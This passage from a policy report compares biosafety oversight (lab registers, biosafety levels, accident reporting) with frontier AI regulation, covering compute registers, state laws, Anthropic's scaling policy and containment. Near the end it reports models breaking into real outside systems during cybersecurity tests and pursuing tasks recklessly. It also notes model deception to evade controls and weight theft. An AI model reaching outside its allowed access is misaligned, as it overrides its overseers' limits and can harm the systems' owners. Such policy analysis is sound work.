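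A fixed threshold also covers more sites as chips improve. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, are more than twice as fast on 16-bit numbers, so fewer than 50,000 of them reach 10^20. A regulator could raise the threshold every year, but then older clusters would drop off the register even though they would be as capable as before.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule that would have required regular reports. No equivalent federal duty appears to have replaced it. Export controls give officials some information about chips sent abroad, but they don't provide a register of clusters at home. The European Union collects yearly reports from data centres above 500 kilowatts under its Energy Efficiency Directive. Those reports cover matters such as energy and water use and contain little about AI,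 but they show that a government can register data centres as buildings.

### Outside counts and smuggled chips

Without official figures, the best public count is Epoch AI's database of clusters, which Pilz and colleagues estimated to cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The database probably misses small clusters more often than large ones, because a few thousand chips in a rented hall attract much less attention than a giant site.

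Outsiders can also estimate the total from chip sales, since so few companies make the chips. There is no good equivalent for laboratories, because pathogens multiply and sales records can't show how much of one exists. But smuggling makes chip sales records unreliable, particularly as a guide to where the chips end up. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A single data centre with 140,000 H100s would exceed the American threshold on either number format, but if the chips were spread evenly over 50 sites, each site would have 2,800 and be far below it.

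Smuggling distorts national counts more than the world total. The manufacturer knows it made the chips, but its records may place them in Singapore or Malaysia when they are running in China. The buyer also has a strong reason to hide the site from anyone counting facilities.

### State laws that follow the developer

With no federal rule, American states have begun to regulate frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration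 for large developers. Both laws also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents.

Illinois has gone furthest on inspection. Its law is the first to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like the select agent programme, the law requires outside checks on an organisation's work. But independent firms will do the audits, whereas Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that government staff carry out all inspections under the select agent programme.

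All three laws regulate the company that develops a model. If a cloud company owned 200,000 chips and rented them all out, it would not have to register in New York or commission an audit in Illinois unless it also developed frontier models itself. A developer has the same duties whether it trains in Texas or Abu Dhabi, which is an advantage because the work can move easily between data centres. The laws are weakest against people who have not developed a model. Someone who steals a model's weights and runs them on rented chips is not a frontier developer, and the owner of the chips has no duty under these laws to detect this.

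### Declarations and the nuclear model

Countries that have joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and research. In the closing session at Istanbul, participants discussed where they might press for changes. Hottes and colleagues report that one idea was for future declarations to cover safety and security at all BSL-4 laboratories and a representative selection of BSL-3 ones. This would have shown normal practice without requiring governments to describe thousands of laboratories.

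The existing declarations show the limits of a voluntary system. SIPRI reports that around 40% of member states submit nothing in a given year and that some of the others keep their submissions private. The convention has no means of checking what states declare. In 2023 King's College London pointed out that countries still had no duty to declare "BSL-3+" laboratories like Palese's, although scientists had used some of these laboratories to make dangerous viruses more transmissible.

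In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes much stricter oversight for AI. An international agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies, and he points out that the AI chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

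Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording it in a registry, with random checks on who holds it. Inspectors could then look for particular missing chips, which would address smuggling directly. He also describes a way to detect secret training without reading anyone's data. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

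Nuclear inspection is a better model than laboratory oversight for the very largest sites. Nuclear inspectors keep account of a scarce material, and advanced chips are similarly scarce, whereas a laboratory can grow more of a pathogen from a single vial. The politics have become less favourable since Belfield wrote. He treated the American executive order as the start of a system that other countries could join, but the order was revoked four months later.

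Belfield also lists developments that would undermine his argument, including much more efficient algorithms and better methods for training one model across several distant sites. Efficiency gains already let people run older models on small clusters, and inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss them. For those models, a list of registered holders, more like the one in the select agent programme, would be more useful than a list of buildings.

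## Safety levels, accidents and accident reporting

### Criticism of the four levels

An engineer designing a laboratory can look up a biosafety level and find a complete set of precautions. Hottes and colleagues report that many people at the Istanbul meeting found four levels too coarse for the range of risks that laboratories face, and complained that measures designed for particular risks had become general-purpose "canned solutions". They put much of the blame on funders, who often insisted on one of the standard levels and so stopped architects and engineers from considering cheaper equipment that might have been good enough for the work.

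Extra precautions can also make work more dangerous. Allan Bennett of Britain's Health Protection Agency said that respirators, isolators and some safety cabinets make it harder for workers to see and use their hands, which can cause more splashes. Staff may also neglect the simplest precautions. Bennett cited a University of Utah study of BSL-2 laboratories in which only 46% of staff took off their gloves when they left, 10% cleaned their hands and 72% touched their faces while working. Training did not predict which laboratories did better. Staff who handle deadlier organisms may well be more careful, but the study suggests that a laboratory's official safety level is a poor guide to how people behave in it.

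Participants had similar doubts about the risk groups for organisms. One said that authorities usually assume a new pathogen is highly dangerous and rarely reconsider unless it causes an outbreak that overwhelms the health system. Singapore's response to H1N1 influenza fits this description. In May 2009 its health ministry required BSL-3 for growing the virus, but the pandemic prompted a better risk assessment, and the ministry then allowed the work at BSL-2 in safety cabinets.

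### Precautions for each procedure

Many participants wanted to start again and assess each laboratory's actual work. Their favourite example was new guidance from the Global Laboratory Initiative, an international group of tuberculosis specialists. Thomas Shinnick of the CDC explained that tuberculosis laboratory workers are three to nine times as likely to catch the disease as other laboratory workers, often because they don't realise a procedure is releasing bacteria into the air. The group therefore sorted procedures by how likely each was to do this. The table is based on the account by Hottes and colleagues.

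| Risk of airborne bacteria | Work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Examining smears of sputum (coughed-up mucus) under a microscope | Open bench, restricted access, adequate ventilation |
| Moderate | Processing sputum for smears, cultures or molecular tests | Separation from public areas, closed windows, inward airflow, a safety cabinet certified every year |
| High | Handling bacteria grown in culture, which includes nearly all research | The moderate-risk precautions, plus an autoclave on site, double doors and sealed windows |

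The precautions are based on how tuberculosis bacteria behave. A smear contains few bacteria, and the sticky material around them keeps them out of the air. Even the high-risk laboratory does not have to be airtight for fumigation. The bacteria rarely become airborne again once they settle, so staff can disinfect the surfaces instead. Shinnick said the resulting set of precautions did not match any of the four biosafety levels.

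Under this approach, a country with little drug-resistant tuberculosis might need many tuberculosis laboratories but only one at BSL-3. Participants said that the Global Fund, a major donor for tuberculosis work, was only beginning to accept other kinds of laboratory. They also said that many BSL-3 projects it had already approved were going ahead.

WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* has since moved in the same direction. Earlier editions classified organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level, but the fourth edition, published in 2020, starts with a risk assessment and adds precautions to a common core set. Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, including Bennett (2018), called the planned change a "risk-based reboot" in a *Science* article that the National Academies cite.

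Several supporters of having laboratories analyse their own risks admitted that this takes more data and expertise than following the safety levels. Tuberculosis is unusually easy to analyse because it is an old disease with standard tests. Willy Tonui of the African Biological Safety Association told the workshop that most African institutions had no designated safety officer and that written guidelines were often missing. Laboratories in this position can follow a list of precautions more easily than they can analyse their own risks, and some participants wanted minimum standards for them to aim at.

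Uwe Mueller-Doblies of the Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright, England, proposed the most demanding safety target. His institute aimed for no more than one serious release every 500 years. To know whether it meets such a target, a laboratory needs to know how much each safeguard reduces the risk and how often that safeguard fails. Two safeguards against the same danger should not share an electricity or steam supply, because one fault could then disable both. If 100 laboratories each had one serious release every 500 years, there would be one somewhere about every five years.

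### Equipment that did not work

A laboratory can also have the right equipment and still be poorly protected. Teck-Mean Chua of the Asia-Pacific Biosafety Association described a survey that his association and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization carried out in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories in seven countries. About 30% of the Class II safety cabinets tested failed because they were badly designed or faulty. These cabinets draw air away from the worker and filter it, so a faulty one may expose a technician who believes it is safe. Cabinets were often switched off, some laboratories had unreliable electricity and no generator, and many BSL-3 facilities had design faults or staff who ran them incorrectly.

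Hottes and colleagues do not report how many cabinets the surveyors tested or how they chose the laboratories, so 30% is not a reliable failure rate for the region. It is still high enough to show that a laboratory's stated safety level does not prove that its protection works.

Richer countries had failures too. Builders working near the CDC's new BSL-4 laboratory in Atlanta cut a grounding cable, one of several problems with the laboratory's backup power. At Texas A&M University, CDC inspectors did not detect an exposure that later led to a case of brucellosis, a bacterial disease.

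### The accident record

Researchers have documented more than 4,000 laboratory-acquired infections between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal, and more than 1,200 between 1978 and 1999, 22 of them fatal. Documented infections fell from roughly 80 a year to fewer than 60, and deaths from three or four a year to about one. Hottes and colleagues warn that both totals are probably too low because many infections go unreported. Nobody can calculate the risk per worker from these totals without knowing how many people worked in laboratories.

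Most of these infections harmed only the worker. In May 2004, an experienced technician at Russia's Vector Institute died after pricking herself with a needle carrying Ebola-infected blood. She was the only victim. In Beijing that year, however, two laboratory workers caught severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), and seven other people then became infected, one of whom died. Cheng Cao of the Beijing Institute of Biotechnology gave the workshop a total of eight cases rather than nine.

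Singapore had a laboratory case of SARS after it had contained the 2003 epidemic. Investigators found structural faults, overcrowding, poor training and no inventory of infectious samples. They also blamed the lack of national standards. In 2005 parliament passed a law that led to yearly certification of BSL-3 laboratories.

In the best-known British accident, foot-and-mouth disease broke out in livestock in August 2007, most likely because the virus had escaped through badly maintained pipes at Pirbright. Mueller-Doblies's institute had its laboratory at the same site, and his target of one release in 500 years dates from four years after the outbreak.

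### Why participants wanted accidents reported

Bennett said that accurate counts of infections would be the best direct evidence of whether precautions work, but that few governments required laboratories to report infections. Tonui described African laboratories with hardly any system for recording errors or infections. Without such records, a laboratory that removes a second air filter to save money cannot tell whether it has become less safe.

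Several participants therefore suggested voluntary reports to an international authority of both infections and near misses, which are mistakes that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. Hottes and colleagues note that infections are harder to attribute to laboratory work where a disease is common, because a technician may have caught it at home. Another participant proposed measuring how well precautions work before anyone falls ill, for instance by counting splashes of fluorescent liquid on workers' clothing.

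In 2010, *Biological Laboratories*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), examined reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and health care as possible models for laboratories. American laboratories must report the theft, loss or release of a select agent, but this requirement doesn't cover accidents with other organisms. In 2022, NSTC's *Evidence-based Laboratory Biorisk Management Science & Technology Roadmap* still listed research needed to put laboratory safety on a firm scientific basis. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* argues that decisions about risk should draw on reports of accidents and near misses, much as the participants in Istanbul had.

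### Anthropic's AI safety levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels. More capable models would need stricter safeguards. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

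Anthropic's policy soon had problems that biosafety specialists would have recognised. At first "ASL" described both models and safeguards, which is like using one number for both an organism's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024 and kept the term for safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

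Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still uses ASLs for the safeguards on existing models, but calls a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future ones. Under the policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that its models are safe, for example that neither users nor people who steal the weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

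This is close to what the critics in Istanbul wanted, and it has the same weakness, because a convincing argument needs good data. It also relies on a company to judge its own product. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide. For now it plans to have outside experts review some of its risk reports. It will also commission a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures. This check will not cover how well the safeguards work, just as a laboratory inspection might confirm that every cabinet has a certificate without finding the ones that leak.

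Anthropic tests some safeguards directly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find such weaknesses, and Anthropic declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

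The rewrite also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delays mainly when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it needs to match them, though it says it may pause in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy.

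Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A pause in releases does not in itself stop a company from using models internally. In August, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily.

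### Other attempts to borrow from biosafety

The 2023 forum post, written by someone who disclaimed any expertise in biosafety, proposed the US biosafety manual as a model for AI regulation. It highlighted the manual's six-step risk assessment. A laboratory identifies the dangers of the organism, then those of the procedure, and only then chooses a biosafety level. It then consults outside experts, checks its staff's skills and keeps reviewing its precautions. This suggests that much of the criticism in Istanbul applies to funders who skip straight to choosing a level. An AI regulator that copied only the levels would make the same mistake.

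Rose Hadshar was more doubtful about how well the standards work. In 2023 she spent about 40 hours reviewing them for Arb Research, a consultancy, at the request of Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. One expert told her there is often no good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk. She also found a partial shift from fixed lists towards risk assessment. She quoted a 2015 book in which Gaudioso and a co-author blamed ready-made safety levels for complacency.

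Her review contains one encouraging precedent for voluntary AI standards. When the US government issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, they were mandatory only for researchers with federal funding, yet companies seem to have followed them more closely than universities did. Paul Berg, a biochemist who had helped start the discussion, thought companies feared that their neighbours would force them to close. An AI developer that trains in a remote data centre may feel less of that pressure, though it could still lose customers and investors.

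### AI models that reached outside systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. SC Media reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models will tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", partly because of such incidents.

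The configuration error resembles the failure of the pipes at Pirbright, since in both cases people relied on a barrier that was not working. But these models took a series of steps towards a goal once they had a connection, whereas a virus in a drain spreads wherever the water takes it. A second barrier that did not depend on the same settings, as Mueller-Doblies recommended for laboratories, might have stopped the models.

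In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

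### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect, according to The Paypers. A company covered by both laws will usually have to tell New York first. Three days may be too short to find the cause, but a regulator can still use an early warning.

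The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed apparently injured nobody and involved no concealment, so the law probably did not require the company to report them. Participants in Istanbul particularly wanted laboratories to share near misses like these.

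From 2027, California will also publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, without naming the companies. This could give developers some of the pooled evidence that laboratories lack, but only about incidents the law covers.

### Walls and networks

A pathogen has to leave a laboratory physically, as it did in workers' bodies in Beijing and probably through the drains at Pirbright. Someone who steals model weights can copy them over a network, so physical security may not detect the theft. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still shows a plan from October 2024 with 17 security measures. Only one is headed physical security, and it mostly covers searches for intruders and hidden surveillance devices. Most of the others control software, accounts and access to the weights. The list probably understates the role of physical security, because Anthropic rents much of its computing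 from cloud companies that guard their own buildings.

Biology is also becoming less dependent on physical samples. Palese and his colleagues reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus from its genetic sequence, which anyone can send by email. But turning a sequence into a live virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas someone with stolen model weights can rent the chips to run them. Network security therefore matters in both fields, but much more in AI.

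Insiders can get past both walls and network controls. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist with authorised access, yet in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the overall risk. For models that can automate AI research, its current policy recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

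Cutting a cluster off from the internet works best during training and testing. A commercial model has to respond to customers, many of whom want it to browse websites or operate other software, so its operator has to rely on monitoring and on limits to what the model can reach. The operator can also restrict how much data leaves the cluster, which slows theft because the weights of a large model are enormous files. Anthropic described controls of this kind when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

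Laboratories and clusters also differ in how they recover from a failure. The Beijing outbreak ended at about nine cases because health officials could trace and isolate the people exposed. An operator can respond even faster by shutting down a model that misbehaves on the operator's cluster. But the shutdown does not affect weights that someone has already copied to another machine.
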